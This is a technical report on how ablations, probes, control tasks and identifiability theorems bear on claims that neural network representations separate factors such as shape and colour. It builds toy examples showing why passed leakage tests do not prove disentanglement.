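# What ablations and probes show about factorised representations, and why they do not prove disentanglement

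## What it means for a representation to separate factors

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a recording, into a list of numbers at each layer, computed from the list at the layer before. Each list is a representation of the input. In a factorised representation, separate parts of the list carry separate properties, such as shape and colour, or the speaker and the spoken words. Engineers build networks this way for practical reasons. For example, a robot that pushes a cube should act the same when the lights dim, and it will do so more reliably if the numbers that steer its arm carry no information about lighting.

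Because training sets a network's parameters, researchers have to test whether the network came out as planned, usually with ablations and probes. An ablation removes a component and measures what changes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from the representation. Papers often go on to call the representation disentangled, which is a stronger claim than either test can support. Disentanglement means that each part carries information about its own factor and none about the others, over the whole range of inputs.

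### Factors, blocks and readers

A factor is a property of the input that can vary, such as shape, colour, speaker or tense. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) describes factors as things one can change separately, leaving the others alone, and gives the example of an image that arises from light sources, object shapes and surface materials acting together. The survey *Representation Learning* (2012) distinguishes disentangling from the related goal of invariance, which means making a feature less sensitive to some kind of change. A network that discards colour has a shape feature free of colour, but it has not disentangled shape from colour, because it no longer represents colour.

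A block is a designated part of a representation, either a set of coordinates or a subspace (a set of directions that need not line up with single coordinates). The intended factorisation is the designer's assignment of each factor to its own block. *FactorJEPA* (Wanaskar, Jena and colleagues, 2026) gives a model of crowded Indian street scenes three channels, one for road layout, one for agents such as pedestrians and rickshaws, and one for interactions between agents. *SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two blocks for robot manipulation, one for what related observations share and one for what varies between them, such as camera position. Leakage occurs when a block contains information about a factor assigned to another block.

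A reader is anything that takes the representation as input. Later layers are readers, and so are output heads, the final parts of a network that produce its answers. A probe is a reader that a researcher adds. It is a classifier, typically a linear one, trained to predict a factor from the representation while the network is kept frozen. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that a probe's accuracy measures whether information is available, not whether the network uses it.

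Whether information in a representation is available depends on the system reading it. *Use and usability* (2026) describes two classes that lie well apart in a representation, but not in a way that a decoder of limited capacity can exploit. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of someone who can use a street map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk, and so is not using its information about the streets. To find out whether a system can exploit a piece of information, one has to alter the representation and see whether the relevant behaviour changes to match.

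### Two things called ablation

In a training ablation, researchers retrain a network without a loss term (a quantity that training tries to minimise) or an architectural part, then compare it with the original. *GDLAM* (2026) does this for a model whose action codes fall into groups. Removing the loss term that keeps the groups mutually exclusive lowered a standard disentanglement score from 0.88 to 0.61.

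An activation ablation removes a direction, a subspace or a whole block inside an already trained model while it runs, for instance by setting the block to zero. The researcher then checks which outputs get worse. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends interventions like this, which selectively remove or change information, as the usual way to connect what a representation contains with how later computation uses it.

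Papers use "ablation" both for retraining a network without a part and for removing a part from a trained network. Retraining lets the network reorganise around the missing part, so the difference between the two models reflects what that part contributed to training. A trained network has no chance to reorganise when a part is removed, so the damage shows what its current weights depend on. The fall in GDLAM's score after retraining without the loss term is good evidence that the term helped, but it doesn't show what remains mixed in the model that scored 0.88.

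### Four claims

"The representation separates shape from colour" can mean at least four things:

1. Presence: the block contains its factor.
2. Exclusivity: the block contains no other factor.
3. Separate use: readers use the blocks separately, so that the answer about shape depends on the shape block alone.
4. Recovery: the blocks are the true factors behind the data, up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling.

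Concept bottleneck models show that a component of a representation can encode a concept without excluding other information. These networks predict a set of named concepts on the way to their final answer, each from its own component. This training encourages each component to encode its concept but does nothing to keep other information out. To address this, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a second prediction in the opposite direction, from the concept to the component. If the concept alone is enough to predict the component, the component contains no other information.

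The list runs roughly from weak to strong, but separate use does not fit neatly into that order because it concerns the readers as much as the blocks. Exclusivity does not guarantee it. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) fed a network two coordinates in separate units, fully disentangled by construction, and trained it to draw a blurred spot at that position. They withheld a region in the middle of the picture from training, though every value of each coordinate occurred somewhere in the training data. When they asked for a spot inside that region, the network drew several spots by superposing images it had already seen. Its later layers had mixed the two coordinates again. Presence does not guarantee separate use either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* notes that language models can encode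 linguistic properties that their training task never required.

Recovery is a stronger requirement than presence and exclusivity combined. A block that records only whether an object is left or right of centre contains some information about position and none about colour, but the object's exact position can't be recovered from it. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) gives two exact definitions of recovery. In the elementwise version, each estimated variable equals φ(z), where z is a single true variable and φ is a smooth invertible function, and the variables may come in any order. (The "rescaling" may therefore stretch some parts of the scale more than others.) In the block version, an estimated block is an invertible function of the true block, "without leakage from other variables or noise", but the variables inside the block may stay mixed. In both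 versions, the factors to be recovered are the ones that generated the data, which may differ from the ones the designer had in mind.

### A small example with a known leak

In a simple example, each object has two factors, shape *a* and colour *b*. Each factor is +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally likely, so the factors are independent. A network represents each object with two numbers, *a* in block A and *b* + 0.1*a* in block B. The shape head predicts *a* from the sign of A, and the colour head predicts *b* from the sign of B.

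| Shape *a* | Colour *b* | Block A | Block B | Shape head | Colour head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1.1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +0.9 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −0.9 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.1 | −1 | −1 |

The intended factorisation assigns shape to A and colour to B, but B also includes a tenth of the shape value. Because we know the formula, we know that B does not encode only colour, and we can check the result of any exclusivity test against this.

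Hua and colleagues give a general construction for this kind of leak. They leave one block unchanged and add a function of its factor to the other block. In their example, they add the square of the second number to the first, so two states with the same invariant value, (2, 1) and (2, 2), become (3, 1) and (6, 2). The first number now differs between the states, although the invariant value it represents does not. No information is lost, because the added term can be calculated from the second number and subtracted. The leak in the table can be reversed in the same way, since *b* equals B − 0.1A.

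### Which claims each term needs

An intended factorisation can succeed without meeting all four claims. It needs presence in every block, and the readers that the designer cares about must use the blocks as assigned. How much exclusivity it needs depends on those readers. A leak that none of them responds to does no harm, and even a large leak may be tolerable. In *FlowComposer* (2026), which studies recognition of new attribute-object pairings, a disentangling module improved results although each branch still predicted the other's factor far above chance. An intended factorisation does not need recovery. Wanaskar and colleagues, for example, claim "semantic block separation, not coordinate-level identifiability" for their three channels.

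Disentanglement requires both presence and exclusivity for every input. This is a middle position among existing definitions. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) reports that the field has no widely agreed definition. Under one definition, a change in one dimension of the representation corresponds to a change in one factor. Under another, a change in one factor changes only one dimension. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) illustrates the difference with rectangles of length *x* and width *y*, represented by the four numbers *x*, *x*², *y* and *y*³. This representation meets the first definition but not the second, because each number depends on a single factor but each factor changes two numbers. Defining disentanglement in terms of blocks avoids this disagreement, since *x* and *x*² can share a block.

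Definitions of disentanglement still differ in strictness. In *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026) reserve "complete disentanglement" for what this report calls recovery, a one-to-one match between learned and true coordinates. They call a model partially disentangled when some coordinates stay mixed but not every one depends on every other. Under Liang and colleagues' much looser definition, a representation is factorised if some invertible transformation, however complicated, would separate it into blocks that each depend on one factor. The small example meets this definition because subtracting 0.1A from B separates the factors. If its factors were continuous instead of two-valued, Lachapelle and colleagues would call it only partially disentangled. A paper may therefore be right by its own definition to call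 such a model disentangled, even if a reader with a stricter definition would disagree.

The definition needs one more adjustment when factors depend on each other. Yellow fruit is often banana-shaped and hardly ever strawberry-shaped, so a block that encodes only shape still carries information about colour. Almudévar and Ortega therefore measure how much information a block provides about the other factors once its own factor is known. The condition is I(Z; Y′ | Y) = 0, where Z is the block, Y its factor, Y′ the other factors, and I the mutual information, which is zero exactly when Z adds no information about Y′ beyond what Y provides. When the factors are independent, it is enough that a block carries no information about any factor but its own.

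### Why one leak refutes and many passed tests do not prove

Shape is present in block A if some probe can predict it from that block, so one probe that succeeds on fresh data is enough to establish presence. Exclusivity requires that no possible probe can predict shape from block B, on any input. One successful probe on block B disproves exclusivity, but a failed probe rules out only that probe, and there are endlessly many others. Because disentanglement requires exclusivity, failed probes can't prove it either.

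*DirectProbe* (2021) points out that the choice of classifier changes the estimate of what a representation holds, that trying every possible classifier is untenable, and that the usual compromise, a linear probe, can misjudge representations that need a curved boundary. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers nonetheless commonly take low probe accuracy as a sign that a property is missing. The leakage measure of Wanaskar and colleagues also depends on the choice of probe. They train probes of fixed capacity to predict the other channels' factors from each channel, and scale the result so that 0 means no better than a constant guess and 1 means as good as predicting from the factor's own channel. A score of 0 would rule out leakage only for probes of that capacity.

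A representation can pass one test of separation and fail another. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) examines models trained on handwritten digits, whose style code should contain no information about which digit it came from. All the baseline models had a discrepancy near zero on an overall comparison of distributions, which on its own would have suggested a clean separation. Yet a probe could identify the digit from the style code far more often than chance. Even for the two models trained with an explicit penalty on dependence between latent dimensions, the probe was right 74 to 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for random guessing.

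Inputs raise a similar difficulty. Hua and colleagues observe that if viewpoint and lighting always change together in one fixed combination, some other combination of the two never changes in the data and cannot be distinguished from invariant content. No test on such data can detect a leak along that direction. The theory in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) avoids the difficulty by assuming that factors can take every combination of values, which is not true of collections of real fruit. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) defines a local form of disentanglement that has to hold only in a neighbourhood of each point, which is closer to what a finite sample can provide evidence about.

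To refute a claim of disentanglement, a probe must detect the leak in data it has not seen, and the factors must be independent in that data or the analysis must account for their dependence. Refuting the claim reveals little about whether the leak does harm. In the small example, the stray shape signal is a tenth as strong as the colour signal, and whether that matters depends on how block B is used.

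Some papers claim more than their ablations or probes can prove. *DiLA* (2026) studies a video model with separate paths for content and structure. It retrains the model without the parts that learn actions, compares the reconstructed images, and concludes "These results prove" that the removed bottleneck is essential for driving the disentanglement. *Ability-Residual Decoupled Modeling for Affective Cognitive Diagnosis* (2026) is more careful, describing leakage probes as empirical evidence about whether "the intended separation has been achieved" and acknowledging that decoupling mechanisms do not guarantee complete independence.

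Unlike experiments, a mathematical proof can cover all readers at once, but it has to assume something about how the data arose. Hua and colleagues prove that their two blocks separate if, among other conditions, the hidden state follows a stationary Gaussian process and the paired observations together vary every direction of the changing block. An impossibility theorem shows that the factors cannot be recovered from the data alone without some assumption of this kind.

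## What theory says data alone cannot settle

The impossibility results come from independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover separate sources from a mixture of them. The standard example is several microphones recording several people talking at once. ICA assumes that the sources are statistically independent and looks for variables that are independent too. When each recording is a weighted sum of the sources, this works as long as at most one source has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a well-known result that *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) restates. But an image is not a weighted sum of a shape and a colour. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many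 solutions, and they differ by more than the order and scale of the sources.

### Independent variables are easy to make

Darmois published one way to build such solutions in 1952, as *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains. Suppose the data are people's heights and weights, and we replace each weight with the person's weight percentile among people of the same height. The percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so they are independent of height. Height and percentile together still determine weight, so they qualify as two independent sources of the data. But we could equally keep weight and turn height into a percentile, or start from any mixture of the two. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) defines the construction for more variables by repeating the step, conditioning each variable on all the earlier ones.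 *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the outcome absurd because, on independence alone, any observed variable could count as a true source.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of this result for disentanglement. For any two or more independent factors with continuous distributions, infinitely many invertible functions leave the factors' joint distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old factor at almost every point.

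The proof builds such a function in four steps:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, which gives it a uniform distribution.
2. Convert each percentile into a standard Gaussian variable.
3. Rotate the Gaussian variables together, so that each new one is a blend of all the old ones.
4. Undo the first two steps, which restores the original distributions.

Only the third step mixes the factors. With two standard Gaussian factors *z*₁ and *z*₂, one possible rotation gives 0.8*z*₁ + 0.6*z*₂ and −0.6*z*₁ + 0.8*z*₂. Each has variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and their covariance is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so the new pair has the same distribution as the old one. A decoder (the part of a model that turns a representation back into an image) can reverse the rotation and then produce the same image as before. The two models therefore produce the same images with the same probabilities. A method that uses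 only images cannot distinguish them, and any representation it learns will be entangled with respect to the factors of at least one model.

The theorem covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect it to extend to dependent ones. Nor does it make disentanglement hopeless in practice, since real data may have structure that a well-chosen model can exploit. What it rules out is getting there without assumptions about both the model and the data. (In the same paper they trained more than 12,000 models and could not pick out the well-disentangled ones without labels.)

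The clean model and the rotated one in the theorem match on reconstruction error, the quality of generated images and the statistical independence of the latent variables. A training ablation that compares only reconstructed images, like the one in *DiLA*, therefore cannot establish that the factors are separate. Probes avoid this particular limit because they use labels for the factors, which the learner in the theorem does not have.

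### A leak that the decoder undoes

Hua and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. Their leak construction adds a function of the first block to the second, and the decoder can subtract the added term before it generates an observation. Every observation stays the same, although the second block now varies with a factor that belongs to the first.

The small example, where block B holds the colour *b* plus a tenth of the shape *a*, works the same way. This leaky model's decoder computes B − 0.1A before it paints the object, so it draws the same four pictures as a clean model that stores only *b* in block B.

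This leak does leave a statistical trace. Shape and colour are independent, but the leaky blocks have a correlation of about 0.1, so a training penalty on dependence between blocks would favour the clean model. Other entangled models leave no such trace. Suppose block B stores the product *ab*:

| Shape, colour | Clean blocks | Leaky blocks | Product blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | +1, +1 | +1, +1.1 | +1, +1 |
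| −1, +1 | −1, +1 | −1, +0.9 | −1, −1 |
| +1, −1 | +1, −1 | +1, −0.9 | +1, −1 |
| −1, −1 | −1, −1 | −1, −1.1 | −1, +1 |

The clean and product columns contain the same four pairs, each equally often, and differ only in which object gets which pair. Any penalty on dependence therefore has the same value for both models. The decoder recovers colour by multiplying the blocks, because *a* × *ab* = *b*.

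Labels can settle what data alone cannot, if the researcher uses the right test. A probe for colour on the product block performs at chance, so the block fails the test of presence. A probe for shape also performs at chance, so someone who looked only for leaked shape would pass the block. Almudévar and Ortega's conditional measure would detect the problem, because the product reveals the shape once the colour is known.

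### Assumptions that restore identifiability

Theorists rule out the false solutions either by giving the learner more information than single unlabelled inputs or by restricting how the factors produce the inputs. The resulting theorems depend on assumptions about the true factors, and researchers can rarely check those assumptions directly.

**Auxiliary variables.** The learner may have extra information about each input. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) gives the examples of a time stamp, a class label and the environment the input came from. This approach assumes that the factors are independent given the extra variable. Suppose *z*₁ has variance 4 and *z*₂ variance 1 in the morning, and the reverse in the evening. The rotated pair from before then has a covariance of −1.44 in the morning and +1.44 in the evening. These cancel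 when the data are pooled, so the learner can detect that the rotated variables are wrong only if it knows the time of day.

Lachapelle and colleagues point out that conditional independence is not enough. For instance, an extra variable that had no effect on the factors would not help the learner identify them. The assumption is also hard to confirm. Researchers can check whether the learned variables are independent within each context, but this does not show that they are the intended factors. If size and weight are correlated within every context, a method that enforces conditional independence must return variables other than size and weight, and it may still reconstruct the data perfectly.

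**Interventions and matched pairs.** An intervention changes one factor and keeps the rest fixed. In the small example, changing an object's colour moves only block B. Changing its shape reveals the leak in the leaky model, because A moves and B also shifts from +1.1 to +0.9. If the images come from a rendering program, the researcher knows exactly what changed. With photographs, changing the camera angle may also change the shadows.

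Hua and colleagues use pairs of observations that share the invariant factors. Learning to predict one state from another recovers the hidden state up to a rotation, which may still mix the invariant and changing blocks. They then require the invariant block to agree within each pair. If part of the changing block leaked into the invariant block, it would disagree within pairs, as long as the pairs vary in that direction.

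Agreement in a trained model is never perfect, so they also show that the remaining leak is at most √(ε/μ), where ε is the average squared disagreement within pairs and μ is the average squared variation in the direction that varies least. With ε = 0.01 and μ = 1, the leak is at most 0.1. If some direction hardly varies and μ is also 0.01, the bound rises to 1, the largest leak possible for one-dimensional blocks. A small disagreement is therefore weak evidence of a small leak unless the pairs vary enough in every direction. If the recovery up to rotation holds, a researcher can count the directions in which the representation changes across pairs. But to know whether any are missing, the researcher needs the true size of the changing block, which the theorem takes as given.

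**Sparse mechanisms.** Lachapelle and colleagues assume that each action, intervention or past factor affects only a few of the current factors. In their motivating example, a learner sees images of a tree, a robot and a ball, along with the actions taken. If an action moves only the robot, it would shift two variables instead of one in a representation that blends the robot's position with the ball's. A learner that looks for the fewest connections will avoid that blend. It doesn't need to know in advance which factors an intervention affects, because it learns the connections along with the factors.

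The theory also assumes that factors do not affect each other within a single time step. This could fail in ordinary situations, such as when the robot pushes the ball between one frame and the next, so that the ball's new position depends on the robot's new position. Researchers could test the assumption if they had measured positions, but they would then have less need of the theorem. A sparse learned graph does not test the assumption, because training encourages sparsity.

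*Mechanistic Independence* defines factors by how they act on the observation and does not assume that they are statistically independent. The paper gives several versions of mechanistic independence. In one, different factors affect separate sets of pixels. In another, the sets may overlap, but neither may contain the other. A third requires that the true factors give the sparsest description, so that any mixture of them would affect more pixels in total. The theorems also require that no factor splits further into independent parts.

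These three versions seem better suited to separate objects than to the shape and colour of one object. For example, a simple drawing program might let an object's shape vary continuously and blend its edges into the background. A slight change of shape then alters only edge pixels, while a change of colour alters every pixel of the object, including those at the edges. The pixels affected by shape are therefore a subset of those affected by colour, so all three conditions fail.

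The failure matters when a little colour leaks into the shape block. Raising the colour number on its own then also changes the outline slightly, but only at pixels that the colour change would have affected anyway, so the mixed model looks as sparse as the clean one. A leak of shape into the colour block would show up, because changing the shape number on its own would then repaint the whole object.

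A researcher can compute how each block of a learned decoder affects the pixels. But the theorems also put conditions on the process that produced the images, which researchers can inspect only if that process is a simulator. The criterion in the sparsest-description version is also intractable to optimise, as *Mechanistic Independence* acknowledges.

### Having part of the property

Many theorems guarantee only partial recovery of the true factors, and they define partial recovery differently. Lachapelle and colleagues describe partial disentanglement with an entanglement graph, which shows which true factors each learned variable depends on. They use the true causal graph to derive which of these dependencies may remain. *Mechanistic Independence* uses a narrower definition, in which each true factor belongs to exactly one learned block, though a block may hold several factors. A model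 with one block that mixes shape and size and another that holds only colour satisfies both definitions. With continuous factors, the leaky model satisfies only the first, because shape affects both of its blocks.

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, divide the property differently. A block is consistent with its factor if, whenever the block stays fixed, the factor in the generated object stays fixed too, whatever happens to the other blocks. A block is restricted to its factor if changing that block alone changes nothing else about the object. Disentanglement requires both, and neither implies the other. (Lachapelle and colleagues also use the word "consistency", for an unrelated relation between two representations.)

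Shu and colleagues give a second version for encoders, the networks that turn inputs into representations. In this version, one holds a factor fixed, varies the others and checks whether the fixed factor's block moves. In the leaky model, block A does not move when colour varies, so it is consistent with shape. It is not restricted to shape, because changing shape alone also moves block B. Block B is restricted to colour but not consistent with it.

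Their consistency score is 1 minus a ratio. The numerator is the block's average squared movement when its own factor stays fixed, and the denominator is its average squared movement between random inputs. For block B these are 0.02 and 2.02, so the score is 0.99. A model with a known leak can therefore score very close to the maximum, although only a score of exactly 1 would meet the definition.

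Shu and colleagues prove that labels for a factor, pairs of inputs that share its value, or rankings of inputs by its value each guarantee consistency for that factor, provided the model reproduces the distribution of the supervised data. None guarantees restrictiveness, so labelling the content of an image but not its style does not guarantee a disentangled content block. Pairs that differ in only one factor guarantee restrictiveness for that factor instead. These guarantees can be combined. If a model is consistent for factors 1 and 2 together and for factors 2 and 3 together, it is also consistent for factor 2 alone. Consistency for each factor individually implies full disentanglement.

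In practice, consistency and restrictiveness tend to occur together. Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on synthetic images of coloured shapes, each with supervision aimed at only one of the two properties for one factor, and found a strong correlation between the properties. The supervision did not guarantee this correlation, so they attribute it to the models' built-in tendencies, and they suspect that it has led researchers to overestimate what supervision can do. They also found exceptions among models that other researchers had trained, including one that was consistent for object colour without being restricted to it.

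These properties are easier to test than most of the assumptions above. The encoder version needs matched pairs but no labels for the factors' values, and it allows the factors to be dependent. The result still applies only to the kinds of change that the pairs contain.

### A condition that can refute disentanglement

Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, look for signs of entanglement that can be detected without labels or pairs. Under their causal definition, a representation is disentangled if its dimensions stand for features that generate the data and do not affect each other. The features may still be correlated through a common cause, as when an animal's genes influence both its fur and its legs. Wang and Jordan prove that such features must have independent support, meaning that the values one feature can take do not depend on the values of the others.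 On a scatter plot, two continuous features with this property fill a rectangle, though the points may be denser in some parts than in others.

Their example of a violation takes one variable between 1 and 2 and another between 0 and 2, and replaces them with their sum and difference. If the sum is 4, both variables must equal 2, so the difference is 0. If the sum is 1, the variables must be 1 and 0, so the difference is 1. The new pair fails because the range of one variable depends on the value of the other.

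They rescale each dimension to run from 0 to 1, then measure how far each combination of individually possible values is from the nearest combination that occurs. The largest such distance is the violation score. The leaky model in the table scores about 0.09, which is enough to reject it. Its score is above 0 because B can be +1.1 or −0.9 when A is +1, but only +0.9 or −1.1 when A is −1. The product model scores 0, the same as the clean one, although it is thoroughly entangled.

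Mixed continuous variables can also pass a test for independent support. Locatello and colleagues' construction can turn a uniform distribution on a square into another uniform distribution on the same square, so the mixed variables still fill it. With Gaussian variables, any rotation passes because each variable can take any value. Wang and Jordan, whose score is for bounded variables, do prove that independent support identifies the features, but only under several further conditions on how any two candidate representations relate. Those conditions are delicate enough that other researchers found a counterexample to an earlier version of the theorem.

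Rejecting a representation also requires assuming that the common cause makes no combination of the true factors impossible, though it may make some rare. Wang and Jordan treat "the animal is a rabbit" and "the background is the sea" as entangled features, since rabbits do not turn up in the sea. Someone who wants separate blocks for animal and background could reply that this combination is missing from the world itself, so even a perfect encoder would reproduce the gap. A high score therefore counts against a representation only when there is reason to think that every combination of the true factors could occur.

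## Probes and their controls

Researchers who have labels for the factors can test for leakage directly. They usually train a separate probe for each pair of factor and block, then measure its accuracy on held-out inputs. If the factorisation worked as intended, each factor is easy to predict from its own block, and probes on the other blocks do no better than a guess made without the block.

Probing each block for its own factor matters because an empty block passes every leakage test. A block of zeros contains no information about the other factors, and only its failure to predict its own factor shows that it is empty. The baseline for guessing must also account for how common each value is. If 90 per cent of the objects are red, a probe that always answers "red" is right 90 per cent of the time, so 90 per cent accuracy for colour in the shape block is no evidence of a leak.

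### One leak and four scores

In the small example, the values of block B in ascending order are −1.1, −0.9, +0.9 and +1.1, and the matching shapes are −1, +1, −1 and +1, so the shape alternates along the number line. How much of this leak a researcher finds depends on the probe:

| Predicting shape from block B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50% |
| Best single threshold | 75% |
| Non-linear probe | 100% |
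| Best possible decoder, after adding noise of standard deviation 0.1 to B | about 84% |

Logistic regression, the standard linear probe, predicts a probability of shape +1 that can only rise or only fall as B grows. The best fit here rises very gently and crosses one half at zero, so the probe predicts +1 for positive values of B and −1 for negative ones, which is right for the objects at ±1.1 and wrong for those at ±0.9. A single cut at 1.0 would classify three of the four objects correctly. Logistic regression can represent that cut, but its training penalises wrong predictions more heavily when they are confident, and a confident cut at 1.0 would make a very confident wrong prediction for the object at −0.9. A probe with three cuts, at −1, 0 and +1, classifies all four objects correctly.

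The last row of the table changes the representation instead of the probe. The values 0.9 and 1.1 each lie one standard deviation from their midpoint, so Gaussian noise pushes a value past it about 16 per cent of the time. No decoder, however flexible, can correct these errors. With noise of standard deviation 1, the best possible decoder would be right only about 52 per cent of the time. Noise can therefore limit what any decoder can read from a leak, whereas the 50 per cent in the first row is a limitation of logistic regression. Someone who used only logistic regression would see a perfect cross-probe result, with each factor fully readable from its own block and at chance in the other.

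### Control tasks

Flexible probes raise a different worry, which is that the probe may do the work itself and the representation get the credit. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained the same probes on random labels. They studied ELMo, a network that represents each word in the context of its sentence, and probed it for parts of speech such as noun and verb. Their control task works as follows:

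1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, in proportion to how common the tags are.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a probe of the same kind on these labels and measure its accuracy on the evaluation sentences.

No grammatical rule connects the words to their random tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. It can do well, because most words in the evaluation sentences also occur in the training sentences. The comparison gives a score:

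probe selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags but differ greatly in how well they memorise. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a large hidden layer scored slightly lower on the real labels (92.3) than on the control (93.0). Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

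Selectivity can also change a comparison between representations. A one-layer probe tagged words with 97.0 per cent accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 97.1 per cent from a version whose context layers had never been trained. Accuracy therefore shows no benefit from training, but selectivity was 8.8 for the trained layer and 1.6 for the untrained version. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained version relied much more on recognising individual words.

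These controls guard against overstating what a block contains, but they are much less useful for showing that a block has no leakage. In the small example, suppose we give each of the four objects a random label as a control and train the three-cut probe to predict it from block B. The four values of B are distinct, so the probe can learn any labelling perfectly. It scores 100 per cent on both the control and shape, so its selectivity is zero, even though B determines the shape exactly. The probe succeeds on the control because B identifies the object, which means that B leaks every property of the object.

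*Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this difficulty with a language model. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48 per cent on a control task with random tags, so it appeared to be the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain the information needed for a random task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents selectivity as the baseline for probes but treats low selectivity as inconclusive. That is the safer interpretation for leakage too.

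### A control that beat the real probe

Random labels are more helpful for catching a probe that ignores its input. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained non-linear probes on the activations of six language models to predict the answers to simple tasks, such as naming an object's usual colour. A prediction counted as correct if the right word was among the probe's ten highest-ranked guesses. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the colour probe had a test accuracy of 0.824, but the control probe, trained on shuffled labels, reached 0.882. The control scored higher on all six models.

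The task has only about eight colours, so a probe can be right by listing nearly all of them, without using the activations. Nadaf had required a selectivity of at least 0.05 before calling an answer readable, and that rule kept the study from reporting six false discoveries. On another task, which was to name a word's first letter, the probe for one model scored 0.912 and its control scored 0.346, a gap that the same shortcut cannot explain.

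The activations may still contain information about colour. Nadaf takes the result as evidence that none of the decoders could recover it, but allowing ten guesses among eight colours is a very poor test of that. Scoring only the top guess would have been more informative. An 80/20 split of the 85 objects also leaves only 17 for testing, so the gap between 0.824 and 0.882 is one object. The control may even have had an advantage, because it drew its labels uniformly from the set of colours, and colours that are rare among the real labels would have appeared more often in its training data.

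Nadaf's control also differs from Hewitt and Liang's in that it cannot detect memorisation. Hewitt and Liang tested on words that the probe had mostly seen in training, so it could score well on their control by memorising labels. Nadaf tested on new objects, whose random labels the probe could not predict, so a high control score can only come from the mix of labels and the scoring rule. Researchers who report selectivity should therefore state how they divided the data.

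### Why a probe gives only a lower bound

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that a good probe need not be simple. They treat probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation and a property, which they say removes the distinction between a probe that learns the task and one that finds structure in the representation. They conclude that researchers should always prefer a flexible probe if it predicts the property better on new data, because it reveals more of that information.

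Their argument also shows what a leakage probe can establish. Let Y be a factor and Z a block assigned to some other factor. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the factor before anyone looks at the block, which is 1 bit for a shape that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The conditional entropy H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer of the block. The leaked information is the difference:

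I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

Nobody can compute H(Y | Z) directly, because it depends on the true probabilities p(Y | Z). A probe supplies its own probabilities q(Y | Z), and the researcher can measure its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ q(Y | Z) over the data. We can split the logarithm into two parts:

−log₂ q(Y | Z) = −log₂ p(Y | Z) + log₂ [p(Y | Z) / q(Y | Z)]

The first part averages to H(Y | Z). The second averages to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, which is never negative. The cross-entropy is therefore at least as large as H(Y | Z), and so:

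I(Y; Z) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy of the probe

For shape in block B, logistic regression has a cross-entropy of about 0.993 bits, so it establishes a leak of at least 0.007 bits. The three-cut probe can bring its cross-entropy as close to zero as we like, which establishes a leak of 1 bit, the whole of the shape. Both statements are true of the same block. (After adding noise of standard deviation 0.1, the true figure is about 0.49 bits.)

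The bound holds for the average over all data, and a finite test set only estimates that average. The researcher also has to use data that the probe did not train on, because a probe that has memorised its training labels can have a cross-entropy near zero on them even if the block contains nothing about the factor.

A probe that finds nothing gives a lower bound of zero on the mutual information, which is uninformative because mutual information is never negative. The true value may be higher, either because the probe's family does not include the right function or because the probe had too few examples to learn it. A researcher can therefore report only that probes of a given family, trained on a given number of examples, found no leak. Similarly, if a probe extracts 0.5 bits from one model's block and 0.1 bits from another's, the second block may still contain more information in a form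 that the probe cannot use.

### What an upper bound would take

To show that a leak is small, a researcher would need to know how far the probe is from the best possible one. Pimentel and colleagues face this problem when they compare a representation with a degraded version of itself, such as one that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. They use this degraded version as a control in place of random labels, and *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the representation are equivalent controls. Pimentel and colleagues derive an upper bound on the information that the full representation adds, but the bound includes the probe's divergence from the true probabilities, which is unknown.

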